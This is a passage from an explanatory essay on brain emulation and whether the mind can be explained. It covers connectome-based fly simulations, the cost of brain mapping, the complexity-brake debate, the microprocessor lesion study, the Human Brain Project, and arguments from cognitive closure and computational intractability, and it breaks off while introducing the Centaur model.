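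Two weeks after Eon's announcement, Bing Brunton, John Tuthill and colleagues at the University of Washington released a demonstration of this problem that they had already been working on. Their "digital sphinx" is the fly with a worm's connectome mentioned earlier. They simulated the worm's 302 neurons, using synapse counts to set the strength of the connections and chemical messengers to set whether they excited or inhibited other neurons. The fly's body had 148 sensors measuring its joint angles and movements. The researchers mixed these signals at random and fed them to the worm's 82 sensory neurons, regardless of whether a neuron normally detects touch, smells or something else.

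At the other end, an artificial neural network called a decoder converted the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for 42 actuators in the fly's six legs. The team trained only the decoder and left the worm's wiring unchanged. They used deep reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many actions and adjusts itself to earn more reward. The decoder earned reward for matching the recorded leg movements of real flies.

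The sphinx walked with the joint angles and coordination of a real fly. Its neural activity also looked plausible, because signals from the stepping legs made it rise and fall in rhythm. But a worm has no legs, and a fly has more motor neurons for its legs than the worm has neurons in total. The worm's connectome only supplied varied signals, which the decoder learned to turn into walking. Brunton's team argues that a randomly connected network could have done the same.

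A realistic video is therefore very weak evidence that the brain inside is right. If a trained network sits between the brain and the body, it can make up for almost any mistake in the brain. Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory told The Transmitter that the sphinx suggests a useful check, which is to replace the connectome with a random one and see whether the animal still behaves the same way. Shiu and colleagues had already run a similar check for feeding. When they shuffled the connection strengths, the behaviour almost always disappeared, which is better evidence for their model than anything in Eon's video. The company hasn't published enough detail for others to run the same check on its walking fly.

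After the release of the male connectome in September 2026, people posted another wave of videos, showing virtual flies playing the rhythm game Beat Saber and the shooting game Doom, working in Minecraft and controlling a robot. Mineault enjoyed the videos, but he looked at the projects whose code he could find and concluded that most don't show a brain turning sensations into actions. In those projects, he writes, "the connectome is beside the point". The Beat Saber fly's creator said that it had learned one track and couldn't play others, and it made little use of what it saw. Other projects trained a flexible network on top of the connectome, or used training to change the connectome itself.

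### Fish and mice

Larval zebrafish let researchers connect wiring with activity, because they are transparent and their brains are small enough to map whole. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons describes a project in which researchers recorded about 70,000 neurons in one young fish while it performed simple tasks, then preserved the fish and imaged its brain with an electron microscope. They published the recordings in 2025 as a test for models that predict brain activity. By September 2026 Google had released a preliminary version of the combined data, but people were still correcting the wiring map.

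The fly model leaves out learning. Januszewski and Jain also describe a study of learning in the elephantnose fish, in which researchers mapped part of the hindbrain and combined the wiring with other evidence about how its connections change. Januszewski and Jain, whose team took part, call the result the most complete account so far of how learning works in a vertebrate brain. It covers one circuit that helps the fish predict what it will sense.

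The largest detailed map of mouse brain tissue covers a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, and was published in 2025 by a project called MICrONS. According to the Science Museum's *The most complete map of a brain is unveiled today*, the teams used a mouse whose neurons glow when active and recorded its visual cortex while it watched films and YouTube clips. They then cut the same tissue into more than 25,000 slices and photographed each one. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* says the piece contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, and that people have checked only a small fraction of the neurons. The piece has nearly as many neurons as a whole fly brain, but only about 0.2 per cent of those in a mouse brain.

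Researchers can check a model of this tissue against the activity they recorded in it, which they couldn't do with the original worm map. But they can't use the model to explain what the mouse did, because most of the signals entering the tissue come from unmapped parts of the brain, and the signals leaving it pass through other unmapped regions before they reach a muscle.

Simulations have grown much faster than the data behind them. In 2025 a team from Japan and the Allen Institute in Seattle used the Fugaku supercomputer to simulate a whole mouse cortex, with about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. The simulation showed that a computer can run a model of that size, but it did not reproduce mouse behaviour, and nobody has a complete map of a mouse cortex to compare the model with.

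The simulation with as many neurons as a human brain is even less like the brain it models. Schons explains that its builders, at Fudan University in China, estimated the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain, but MRI is far too coarse to show single cells. They also gave each neuron about 600 synapses on average, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. Such a simulation can have the right number of neurons and still reveal almost nothing about how a person thinks.

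### What a complete map would cost

The first worm map cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money. Recent maps of small animals have cost about $100 per neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues set budgets of $1 billion for a mouse connectome and $100 billion for a human one, as thresholds at which such projects might become realistic. Dividing by the number of neurons gives the price that mapmakers would have to reach:

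Mouse: $1 billion / 70 million neurons ≈ $14 per neuron

H: $100 billion / 86 billion neurons ≈ $1.20 per neuron

At the mouse price, a human map would cost about $1.2 trillion. In one part of his essay, Schons uses a much lower threshold of $1 billion, or about one cent per neuron. Elsewhere he expects the first human map to cost about $100 billion.

Mapping a mouse brain currently costs far more than $14 per neuron. According to Schons's summary of *Scaling connectomics*, a 2023 report from the medical research charity Wellcome, imaging a whole mouse brain would cost $200 million to $300 million, human proofreading would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion, and the project could take 17 years. That comes to roughly $100 to $300 per neuron, almost all of it to pay people to correct the computer's mistakes. Schons also gives a higher figure of about $1,000 per mouse neuron for proofreading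 alone, since a single neuron can take 40 hours or more.

Better software could change this quickly. Schons says that PATHFINDER, a tracing system from Google, reduces human proofreading about 80-fold. If this held across a whole mouse brain, proofreading would cost between about $1 and $13 per neuron, depending on whether the starting figure is Wellcome's or Schons's. Imaging would add $3 or $4. Aligning the images and tracing the cells by computer would add about $11, according to a breakdown of the Wellcome estimate from E11 Bio (2024), a non-profit that is developing its own way to avoid proofreading. The total would be roughly $16 to $28 per neuron, close to the threshold but still above it.

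Schons is more optimistic. He thinks new methods could map a mouse brain for about $100 million in five years, though later in his essay he estimates that the first map would cost in the low hundreds of millions. One method, expansion microscopy, could let ordinary light microscopes replace electron microscopes. Another gives each neuron its own colour code. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, researchers have already imaged entire mouse brains with expansion microscopy, but at a lower resolution than electron microscopy. Nobody has yet produced a complete map of a mouse brain's connections. A US National Institutes of Health programme aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028. Eon hoped to have emulated a whole mouse brain by the same year.

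### Why activity is harder to measure than wiring

Even a free map of every synapse wouldn't be enough to explain behaviour. Zanichelli and colleagues call experimental data the main obstacle to better brain models, ahead of hardware and algorithms. They have an interest in saying so, because they want more funding for the field and Shiu is a co-author. But the modest computing requirements support their claim. Schons estimates that about 20 modern graphics processors could run a simple model of all the neurons in a mouse, and that a 1980s chip could have run one of the worm.

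Data on activity lags furthest behind. Researchers can spend years slicing and photographing a dead brain, but they can only record activity in a living animal, and every method has drawbacks. Electrodes detect individual spikes but damage the tissue and reach few cells. Microscopes can follow many more cells, but light doesn't travel far into a brain, and the glowing indicators are too slow to show every spike. Nobody has recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once. The closest attempts have reached about 80 per cent in larval zebrafish and half in the worm.

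Researchers are far from recording the activity of every neuron in a mouse or human brain. The best recordings in mice cover about a million neurons about 20 times a second, which gives 20 million measurements a second. Recording all 70 million neurons 200 times a second, the rate Schons uses, would give 14 billion, or 700 times as many. A human brain would require 17.2 trillion, or 860,000 times as many as the best mouse recordings provide. Schons says the amount of data researchers can record has grown about 1,000-fold in 40 years.

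As with the worm, modellers need these recordings to fill in what the wiring leaves out. Several different models can often fit the same passive recordings, so researchers also have to stimulate or silence particular neurons.

Shiu and colleagues gave every neuron in their fly model the same properties and still made good predictions, mostly about which neurons would take part in a quick response to a taste or a touch. The model can't show why a hungry fly reacts differently from a full one, or how a fly remembers a smell. To explain those, researchers need to know how neural activity changes with the animal's state and experience.

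Researchers are unlikely to record a whole mouse or human brain in that much detail. They could instead learn from small animals how a neuron's shape, connections and molecules determine what it does, then use this to infer the activity of larger brains from preserved tissue. Schons calls this approach speculative, but his forecasts partly depend on it. He expects an accurate model of a fly or larval fish brain in three to eight years, a mouse brain in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human brain by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He says the costs could easily be ten times higher and the human model could take 20 to 50 years longer. The human model would combine data from many people, so it wouldn't have the memories or personality of any of them.

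## Does the brain's complexity slow down understanding?

Schons forecasts an accurate human brain model by the late 2040s, assuming that neuroscience will keep advancing quickly. But Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves argued in 2011 that understanding the brain gets harder as scientists learn more. Their *MIT Technology Review* article, "The Singularity Isn't Near", responded to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who predicts that machines will far surpass human intelligence by about 2045, an event he calls the singularity. Allen was himself backing brain research at an institute that set out to map the visual cortex, according to Scientific American's *Modular complexity, and reverse engineering the brain*.

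### Allen and Greaves's argument

AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* (2015) breaks the article into premises, which come to roughly this:

1. Human-level machine intelligence requires the right software as well as fast hardware.
2. Engineers could get that software by understanding the brain in detail, by copying a brain, or by building something equivalent from scratch.
3. Detailed understanding is unlikely by 2045, because scientists have barely begun to explain cognition and their progress is irregular and not speeding up.
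4. A copy is unlikely by 2045, because even a good scan is useless without knowing how the scanned parts behave.
5. An equivalent built from scratch is unlikely by 2045, because AI research is far from producing one and is not improving exponentially.
6. So human-level machine intelligence is unlikely by 2045.

Allen and Greaves use the term "complexity brake" for the claim that each advance in understanding the brain reveals more to explain. Kling's *The Complexity Brake* quotes their argument that a computer has billions of identical transistors, while evolution and the environment have refined every circuit in the brain individually. They argue that the closer scientists look, the more variation they find, and the more specialised their theories become. They add that breakthroughs are unpredictable, and that some force researchers to reconsider what they thought was settled.

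For the second route, Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* quotes a comparison with birds, in which a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy is not enough to simulate flight. Researchers have had the worm's wiring diagram for decades and still have no working copy, which supports the comparison.

The complexity brake is mainly a claim about the first route. Allen and Greaves extend it to AI research too, but engineers have since made much more progress building AI from scratch than their article suggested. Human-level machines could therefore arrive before 2045 even if the brake is real.

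AI Impacts objects that Allen and Greaves assert their rates of progress without measuring them. Even if neuroscience is slow and has a long way to go, that doesn't show whether it will get there before or after a particular date.

### How much can a genome specify?

In *Kurzweil responds* (2011), Kurzweil's main answer to Allen's "complexity brake" is that evolution can't have designed every circuit individually, because the genome is too small to hold that many designs. He concludes that much of the brain must consist of repeated patterns, and that scientists can understand a pattern without studying every copy.

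He had already given the figures in 2010, when he was predicting that scientists would reverse-engineer the brain by about 2030. Gizmodo's *Ray Kurzweil does not understand the brain* and Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) report the steps. Each of the genome's 3 billion base pairs is one of four possibilities, so it carries 2 bits:

3 billion × 2 bits = 6 billion bits ≈ 750 million bytes

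Kurzweil rounds the size of the genome to 800 million bytes. Much of it is repetitive, and he estimates that it would compress to about 50 million bytes. He assigns half of that, 25 million bytes, to the brain, which is equivalent to about a million lines of code.

A list of the brain's connections would be far longer. Picking out one neuron among 86 billion takes about 36 bits. If the brain has 100 trillion connections, the commonly quoted figure, then naming the target of each one takes

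100 trillion × 36 bits ≈ 450 trillion bytes

That is 18 million times as much as Kurzweil's 25 million bytes, or one bit for every 500,000 connections. Even the uncompressed genome is 600,000 times too small, so his compression estimate hardly matters.

So Kurzweil is right that genes can't specify each connection separately. They must encode rules that many cells follow. The fly's brain shows this kind of repetition, with an average of about 14 neurons per type, although it still has more than 11,000 types. But Allen and Greaves mentioned environmental factors as well as evolution, and the genome doesn't limit how much complexity those factors can add.

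A short genome does not necessarily mean the brain has a short explanation. The biologist PZ Myers criticized that inference on Freethought Blogs, where he described the genome as a set of molecular tools with rules for when to use them. The brain takes shape as cells respond to one another during development, and scientists understand only a tiny fraction of those interactions. The same 25 million bytes would mean nothing outside a living cell, which has the machinery to read them, so anyone trying to work out the brain from its genes would have to explain that machinery too.

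Kurzweil agrees that scientists have to examine the brain itself to reverse-engineer it. In Edge's *One Half an Argument* he writes that the genome specifies processes that begin with randomness and then organise themselves. But a short set of rules can produce something very hard to understand. The worm's genome has about 100 million base pairs, or 25 million bytes before compression, the same as Kurzweil's figure for the design of the human brain. A bare list of the worm's 6,200 synapses would take up about 13 kilobytes. Researchers have had both the genome and the synapse list since the 1990s and still can't explain the animal.

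Learning adds information that isn't in the genome. A child adopted at birth grows up speaking the new family's language, so nobody could read the child's vocabulary from its DNA. Kurzweil's argument is therefore most useful for the modest aim of finding a general theory. If the brain learns by a few rules, scientists might explain how it learns without listing everything a person has learned.

Researchers haven't yet found such rules for the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. The cortex has a similar six-layer structure almost everywhere, which suggests that it repeats one basic circuit. But *Computational diversity and the mesoscale organization of the neocortex*, the abstract of a talk, notes that researchers don't agree on what that circuit computes. It also reports little evidence that a uniform system could handle language.

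### Neuroscience methods on a computer chip

Allen and Greaves thought a computer would be easier to understand than a brain because a computer's parts are identical. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested whether the methods of neuroscience could explain even a simple computer. They chose the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip that ran the Apple I and early Atari games. Hobbyists had photographed it under a microscope and traced the connections between its 3,510 transistors, the switches that do the computing. A simulation built from those connections was accurate enough to run the original games.

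Jonas and Kording thus had a perfect connectome and complete recordings of the chip, and they could alter any part of it. They also knew the correct explanation of how the chip works. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and carries it out, for example by adding two stored numbers. The adder consists of logic gates, and each gate consists of a few transistors. This explanation covers all of Marr's levels.

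The researchers used the first ten seconds of *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall* as "behaviours". Nobody played the games, because the simulation was too slow. The researchers then jammed each transistor in the "on" position, one at a time, and checked whether the game still drew its first picture. Jamming any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, 200 stopped two, and 186 stopped only one. The rest made no difference. The 186 transistors do simple jobs such as adding, which one game happened to need and the others didn't. A researcher who knew nothing about computers might have mistaken some of them for transistors specific to *Donkey Kong*.

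The other methods found real patterns but little about how the chip works:

| Method | What it found | Why that explained little |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors by their connections | Several "types" | The transistors are physically alike, and the types mix local and wider features of the circuit |
| Comparing each transistor's activity with screen brightness | A few seemed tuned to certain brightness levels | Those the researchers highlighted had no direct role in setting brightness |
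| Averaging activity over small regions | Rhythms like those in brain recordings | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Testing whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's | Some true influences between regions | It missed others, including one that was obvious from the design |
| Reducing all activity to six patterns | The clock, and the signal for reading or writing memory | Neither shows what the chip does with the data |

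In Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, Anthony Zador of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory said the paper expressed what most thoughtful people already believed. Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute called the comparison between brains and chips "provocative, but misleading". Unlike a chip, brains vary their responses, have backup circuits, and rewire themselves as they learn. In the brain, Sejnowski said, "the software is the hardware", while a chip runs whatever program it is given.

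The point about software is a serious objection to the lesion test. *Donkey Kong* is stored in the game cartridge, so there was no reason to expect parts of the chip to be specific to it. But a person's ability to recognise faces depends on particular connections in the brain, and damaging them can tell researchers something about it. Jonas and Kording accept that their lesions would have been more informative if they had controlled which instructions the chip was running.

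Some of the other differences should have made the chip easier to explain than a brain. It gives the same response every time, has one kind of transistor, and has no backup circuits to hide the effects of damage. If a method produces misleading patterns in a chip, researchers have reason to distrust similar patterns in a brain.

But scientists don't have to apply these methods blindly. Martin Chalfie explained the worm's response to touch by forming a hypothesis from its wiring, then destroying selected neurons to test it. Jonas and Kording say they could have searched for adders if they had known the chip contained some. Their result counts most against the hope that enough data will lead to understanding without a theory.

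Better experiments can also help. In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) evolved a small network to play *Space Invaders*. It scored 337 on average, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for people. When they silenced the neurons one at a time, silencing neuron 0 did no harm, so it seemed unimportant. Yet cutting only its connection to itself did more damage than any other single cut.

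To resolve this, they disabled many combinations of parts. Suppose v(S) is the network's score when only the parts in the set S are working. The contribution of part i, its Shapley value, is

γᵢ = average of [v(S with i added) − v(S)]

The measure is an average over random orders of adding parts, where S is the set of parts added before i. By this measure, neuron 0 was the most important, and most of its importance came from its self-connection. The researchers could then look at how it worked, and found that the key contributions came from neurons inhibiting themselves and each other. N parts have 2ᴺ combinations, too many to test in a large system, so they used a sample. Even so, a method that had failed on single parts worked much better on groups.

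### Two promises to simulate a human brain

In July 2009 Henry Markram, who led the Blue Brain Project at the Swiss university EPFL, told a conference in Oxford that a detailed model of the human brain was possible within ten years. In 2013 the European Commission launched the Human Brain Project, which Markram had championed. Upworthy Science's *How the Human Brain Project Built a Mind of its Own* gives the project's goal as simulating the entire human brain on a supercomputer by 2023, four years later than Markram's 2009 forecast.

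Other neuroscientists objected almost at once. In 2014 more than 250 threatened to boycott the project, and Peter Dayan of University College London called its large-scale simulation "radically premature", according to reports from the time quoted in Mind Matters (2020). A review panel then demanded reform. According to *The Human Brain Project Hasn't Lived Up to Its Promise*, the effort became a software project that organises data and builds tools for other people's models. Its scientific director, Katrin Amunts, replied that shared research infrastructure had been part of the plan from the start.

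In 2015 Markram and his collaborators published a simulation of about 30,000 rodent neurons. A human brain has more than 2 million times as many. Futurism's *Oversold Science* reports that some researchers considered the simulation a waste of resources. Anne Churchland, a neuroscientist then at Cold Spring Harbor, said she could do her work with models of hundreds of thousands of neurons and didn't see what 70 billion would add.

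Neither the Human Brain Project, which ended in 2023, nor Blue Brain, which closed in 2024, produced a simulated human brain. Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*, a reprinted *Nature* feature, still credits the Human Brain Project with notable achievements. The project's researchers made detailed maps of at least 200 brain regions and worked on implants to treat blindness. Human Brain Project's *Pioneering Digital Neuroscience* reports 3,137 publications and a cost of €607 million, including contributions from partners. The €1 billion that reports often mention was the budget at launch.

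An independent panel reviewed all ten years of the project for the European Commission. The Commission's summary, *Human Brain Project 10 years assessment* (2024), praises the project's brain atlases, simulation platforms and brain-inspired computing, and says that it established "a new paradigm of digital neuroscience". EBRAINS's *Independent expert report* calls the panel's conclusion "strongly positive", though EBRAINS is the research infrastructure that the project created. The praise is for what the project became after the reform, and the project still missed its original goal.

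Both failures fit Allen and Greaves's forecast that copying a brain would take much longer than enthusiasts expected, but they are weaker evidence for the complexity brake itself. Dayan complained that neuroscientists knew too little to begin, which could be true even if learning more made the rest easier. The Human Brain Project also changed course early, so it didn't spend ten years pursuing its original goal. Hardware was probably not the main obstacle, since others have now simulated networks with as many neurons as a human brain without reproducing human thought.

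### Could anyone measure the brake?

The brake could be mild or severe. Suppose scientists have an amount D left to explain and learn r each year, but each unit they learn reveals b new units to explain. The time remaining is

D / (r × (1 − b))

The brake doubles the time if b is 0.5 and multiplies it by ten if b is 0.9. If b is 1 or more, the work never finishes. Allen and Greaves's argument only requires a delay long enough to push completion past 2045, but they don't estimate b.

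It is hard to measure how much the brain's complexity slows understanding, because understanding has no obvious unit. If we count known mechanisms, the slowdown looks large. Dettmers (2015) lists discoveries about neurons, including that proteins inside them process information even when the cell isn't firing. He argues that such findings raise estimates of the brain's computational complexity by orders of magnitude. But a mechanism can be real and still make little difference to a particular explanation. The fly model of Shiu and colleagues leaves out nearly everything inside the neuron and still predicts what makes a fly extend its proboscis. In the worm, by contrast, leaving out peptides makes some predictions badly wrong. Researchers usually have to build the simpler model and test it to find out which details matter.

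*A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) proposes that someone understands a circuit better when they can describe it faithfully in fewer bits. A stored simulation of the whole circuit wouldn't count as understanding. If the brain's complexity were slowing understanding, descriptions would keep getting longer for the same accuracy. Nobody has tracked this across the history of neuroscience, but in some cases the description has become much shorter.

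One is the nerve impulse. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley described how a large nerve fibre in the squid produces one:

C dV/dt = I − g_Na m³h(V − E_Na) − g_K n⁴(V − E_K) − g_L(V − E_L)

V is the voltage across the membrane, C is its capacity to store charge, and I is the injected current. The next two terms are the currents carried by sodium and potassium, and the last is a small leak. Each g is how easily that current flows when its path is fully open, and each E is the voltage at which that current stops. m, h and n change with voltage and control how far the sodium and potassium paths are open. Sodium flows in and raises the voltage, then its path shuts while potassium flows out and brings the voltage back down.

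Hodgkin and Huxley set the numbers in these equations from experiments in which they held the voltage fixed. They then calculated that a freely travelling impulse would move at 18.8 metres a second; the measured speed was 21.2. The same equations accounted for the impulse's shape, its threshold and the short pause before the fibre can fire again, which had until then been separate facts.

Biologists have since found many more kinds of ion channel. Sebastian Seung explains in Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations* that different parts of a neuron have different channels, or different numbers of them, so in principle every neuron behaves in its own way. This is the variation that Allen and Greaves describe. But modellers can usually represent a new channel by adding another term of the same form, so they have more to measure but don't need a new theory each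 time.

The explanation of the fly's sense of direction became simpler in a different way. In the 1990s, theorists proposed that rats keep track of their heading with a ring of neurons. Each neuron excites its neighbours and inhibits those further away, so only one patch of activity can survive, and it moves around the ring as the animal turns. In 2015, Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman saw such a patch in the fly's central complex, in cells that physically form a ring. It followed the fly's turns, even in the dark. Two years later, Jayaraman's group used light to create a second patch elsewhere on the ring, and the first one disappeared, as the theory predicts.

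The wiring map of the region has since revealed far more cell types and connections than a simple ring requires. Researchers are still working out what these do, but can now treat many of them as additions to a circuit whose main job they know. They had a good idea of what to look for in the ring before they had the data, which was not the case with the microprocessor.

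## Could a complete explanation be impossible in principle?

The complexity brake, if it is real, only delays an explanation of the human mind. According to other arguments, the mind will never be explained, either because humans aren't equipped to find the explanation or because no adequate model of a brain can exist.

### Minds that may be unable to explain themselves

In the 1970s the linguist Noam Chomsky divided questions about the mind into problems, which people know how to work on even if the answer is a long way off, and mysteries, which the human mind may be unable to solve. He compared people to rats, which can learn many mazes but can't learn to turn right at every prime-numbered junction, because they can't form the concept of a prime number. Evolution shaped human minds too, so it would be a surprising coincidence if our concepts suited every truth about the world. Chomsky counted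 how children acquire grammar as a problem, but suspected that why someone says one thing and not another on a particular occasion is a mystery.

The philosopher Colin McGinn developed this idea in 1989 under the name "cognitive closure". A mind is cognitively closed to a theory if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to understand the theory, even if the theory is true and another kind of mind would find it easy. Applying this to consciousness, McGinn assumed that some natural property of the brain produces experience, but argued that people have no way to discover what it is. People learn about experiences through introspection and about cells and currents by observing the brain, but he argued that neither method shows how the two are connected. He thought reasoning from observations of the brain doesn't help either, because it only leads to more physical concepts.

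Even if McGinn is right about consciousness, scientists might still explain memory, planning or language, because they can describe what these abilities compute without saying what it feels like to use them. Chomsky's version of the argument is a bigger threat to a complete explanation because it could apply to any part of the mind.

The usual reply is that people can extend their minds in ways that rats can't. Instruments detect what our senses miss. For example, researchers have found the neurons that bees use to navigate by polarised light, although people don't navigate this way. Mathematics lets us reason about things we can't picture, such as a point moving through 302 dimensions to represent the activity of 302 neurons. People can also divide up the work, as teams did to map a fly's whole connectome, which nobody can keep in mind. The philosopher Daniel Dennett added that an animal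 that can't grasp a subject can't even understand questions about it, whereas people can ask how the brain produces thought.

None of this proves that every question about the mind has an answer that people can understand. Being able to ask a question doesn't guarantee that we can answer it, and working together won't help people overcome a limit if they all share it, just as a million rats would be no better at prime numbers than one. But nobody has a way to tell a question that humans can never answer from one they haven't answered yet. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, points out that our hunter-gatherer ancestors could not have imagined calculus, yet their descendants invented it.

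### Could any model of a brain be adequate?

Rapaport, a philosopher and computer scientist, was replying to a book in which Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that human-level machine intelligence is mathematically impossible. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) defends the argument against more recent objections. They believe that a machine would need a model of human intelligence, and that nobody can obtain one. If they are right that nobody can obtain such a model, a complete explanation of the human mind is impossible too.

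Landgrebe and Smith distinguish "logic systems", whose behaviour explicit equations can capture, from complex systems. A complex system takes in energy, evolves, depends on its context and has no fixed set of possible states. They consider the brain complex but entirely physical, and accept that a computer could simulate it given the right equations and starting conditions. But that would mean specifying the state of about 10²⁶ particles and everything around them that affects them.

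Their formal argument uses the idea of ergodicity. In an ergodic process, following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. They illustrate the opposite with a gamble in which each round multiplies a player's money by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability:

Average over many players: ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05 per round

Long-run growth for one player: √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.949 per round

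After 100 rounds, players would have on average about 130 times their original stake because a few would win enormous amounts, but the typical player would have only about 0.5% of their stake left.

Landgrebe and Smith argue that human behaviour is non-ergodic too, so a program can't learn it reliably from past examples. Low error on those examples guarantees low error in new situations only if they come from the same distribution, and in human life they often don't.

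But the gamble is non-ergodic, and two lines of arithmetic explain it. Landgrebe and Smith reply that such a simple example doesn't generalise to real complex systems. If so, something besides non-ergodicity must make those systems impossible to model. Their point about distributions applies mainly to programs that extrapolate from examples. A model of a mechanism can work under new conditions, as Hodgkin and Huxley's equations for the nerve impulse did.

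Rapaport objects that Landgrebe and Smith claim a logical impossibility in their book but show only a practical one. They cite Alan Turing's proof that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. That is an example of mathematical impossibility, but they offer no comparable proof about brains. They write that complex systems don't fit "any known type of mathematical model", so someone might still invent a new one. They think this would take a revolution in mathematics, and cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as having ruled one out. Rapaport answers that even great physicists can be wrong about what others will discover. He also notes that a textbook Landgrebe and Smith rely on says complex systems can be understood.

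Rapaport's other objection is that they ask for too much. Every model leaves things out, and people get by with incomplete knowledge of the world. He is defending artificial intelligence, which only requires a machine to perform about as well as people do. An explanation of the human mind must instead describe how people actually think, but it doesn't have to be perfect either, as long as it predicts the effects of new interventions.

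Landgrebe and Smith's claim would also rule out an adequate model of a worm, because they count all organisms, and all of inanimate nature, as complex systems. They allow partial models, so the successful model of fly feeding doesn't refute them. Whether they are right about a whole worm depends on what counts as adequate. If the model has to track every molecule, they are probably right, but by that standard nobody can adequately model a glass of water either. If it only has to predict how the worm responds to new interventions, across all of its behavior, then Boyden and Körding's plan to build a worm model from measured parts could test the claim, and one success would refute it. Nobody has succeeded yet, but researchers can measure what worm models are known to lack, such as connection strengths and peptide signals.

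### A theorem about learning from human behaviour

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, offer an actual proof. They accept that thinking is a form of computation, but say it is "intrinsically computationally intractable" to create a system that thinks like a person. A problem is tractable if some method can solve it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. For an intractable problem, the time can grow much faster. If each extra bit of input doubled the time, for example, 50 extra bits would multiply it by about a million billion.

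They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like program by machine learning. She can collect examples from a distribution D, each pairing a situation s with something a person might do in it. Her task is to find a program A, no longer than a limit K, that satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

Here B is the set of all possible behaviours, B_s is the set of human-like ones in situation s, and n is the number of bits needed to describe a situation. The fraction |B_s| / |B| is the chance that a random guess is human-like. If 10 out of 1,000 behaviours are human-like, that chance is 1 per cent. The program only has to beat random guessing by a margin ε(n), which can be small and can shrink as n grows, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. Dr Ingenia's chance of success can also be small, within the same kind of limit.

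The proof also assumes that her examples contain no errors or bias, that she can use any learning method anyone will ever invent, and that a suitable program exists. The argument is that if she can't succeed under these favorable conditions, real engineers can't either.

The proof works by contradiction:

1. Start with a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. A solver receives examples that pair a string of bits x with a single bit y. Either some short, fast program always predicts y from x, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The solver has to say which. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this puzzle is intractable.
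2. Suppose that Dr Ingenia has a tractable method for learning human-like behaviour.
3. Give her method the examples from the puzzle, treating x as the situation and y as the behaviour.
4. Run the method many times, test the resulting programs on new examples, and keep the best one.
5. If that program clearly beats chance, answer "perfect". If not, answer "chance".
6. This would be a tractable solution to a puzzle that has none, so Dr Ingenia's method can't exist.

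Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects to the third step. Dr Ingenia's method only had to learn from human behaviour, but the puzzle's examples can come from any distribution that a computer can sample quickly, so her method might work on human behaviour and fail on the puzzle. The proof shows that no tractable method can learn every such distribution, and computer scientists have known similar results since the 1980s.

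If the proof applied to human behaviour, it would also apply to recognising the photographs in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, yet neural networks learned to do that in 2012. The proof would even apply to telling whether an image is brighter or darker than average grey, which is trivial to learn.

Human behaviour is highly structured. People playing chess, for instance, nearly always make legal moves. A learning method can exploit this structure if it is designed to suit it, much as certain neural networks suit natural images. To repair the proof, someone would have to define "human-like" precisely and then show that the distribution of human-like behaviour is hard to learn. Guerzhoy doesn't claim that it is easy to learn. The theorem may be mathematically sound, but it doesn't show that learning human-like behaviour is intractable.

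Guerzhoy's objection appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that published the theorem. In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026), he added that such arguments rest on assumptions that are widely believed but unproven. The best known is P ≠ NP, roughly that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. He also notes that a physical process has already produced people. If producing human-level minds is intractable, then either P = NP or human evolution was an almost impossibly lucky accident. This counts against the broad claim that nobody can create such a mind, but not against the theorem, because evolution didn't work by copying examples of human behaviour.

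van Rooij and colleagues still think that scientists can make progress in explaining the mind, only slowly and without automating the work. One difficulty is that different procedures can produce the same behaviour. A sorted list, for example, doesn't reveal which of many sorting methods produced it.

*Intractability in Cognitive Science* (2025) describes a 2021 proof by Patricia Rich and colleagues that it is also intractable for a scientist with data on a mind and some background assumptions to find an explanation of limited length that fits them. In *Computational complexity as a potential limitation on brain behaviour mapping*, Ozkirli and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that complexity may make it impossible to reduce behaviour to measurements of the brain.

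Guerzhoy's question also applies here. If a problem is intractable in general, no fast method can solve every case, but one may still solve the cases that scientists care about. Researchers have already worked out much of how bees integrate a path and how flies track their heading, so at least some explanations can be found. Nobody has shown whether human reasoning or language is one of the harder cases.

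### Centaur: prediction without explanation?

In a 2025 *Nature* paper, Marcel Binz and colleagues described Centaur, a model that predicts people's choices in psychology experiments better than most existing theories do. Its success raises the question of whether such a model explains anything.

The team wrote out 160 experiments as text, including gambling, memory and learning tasks, with more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. They then tuned Llama 3.1, Meta's 70-billion-parameter language model, to predict each choice from the text that came before it. They held back the data from a tenth of the participants to test the model.

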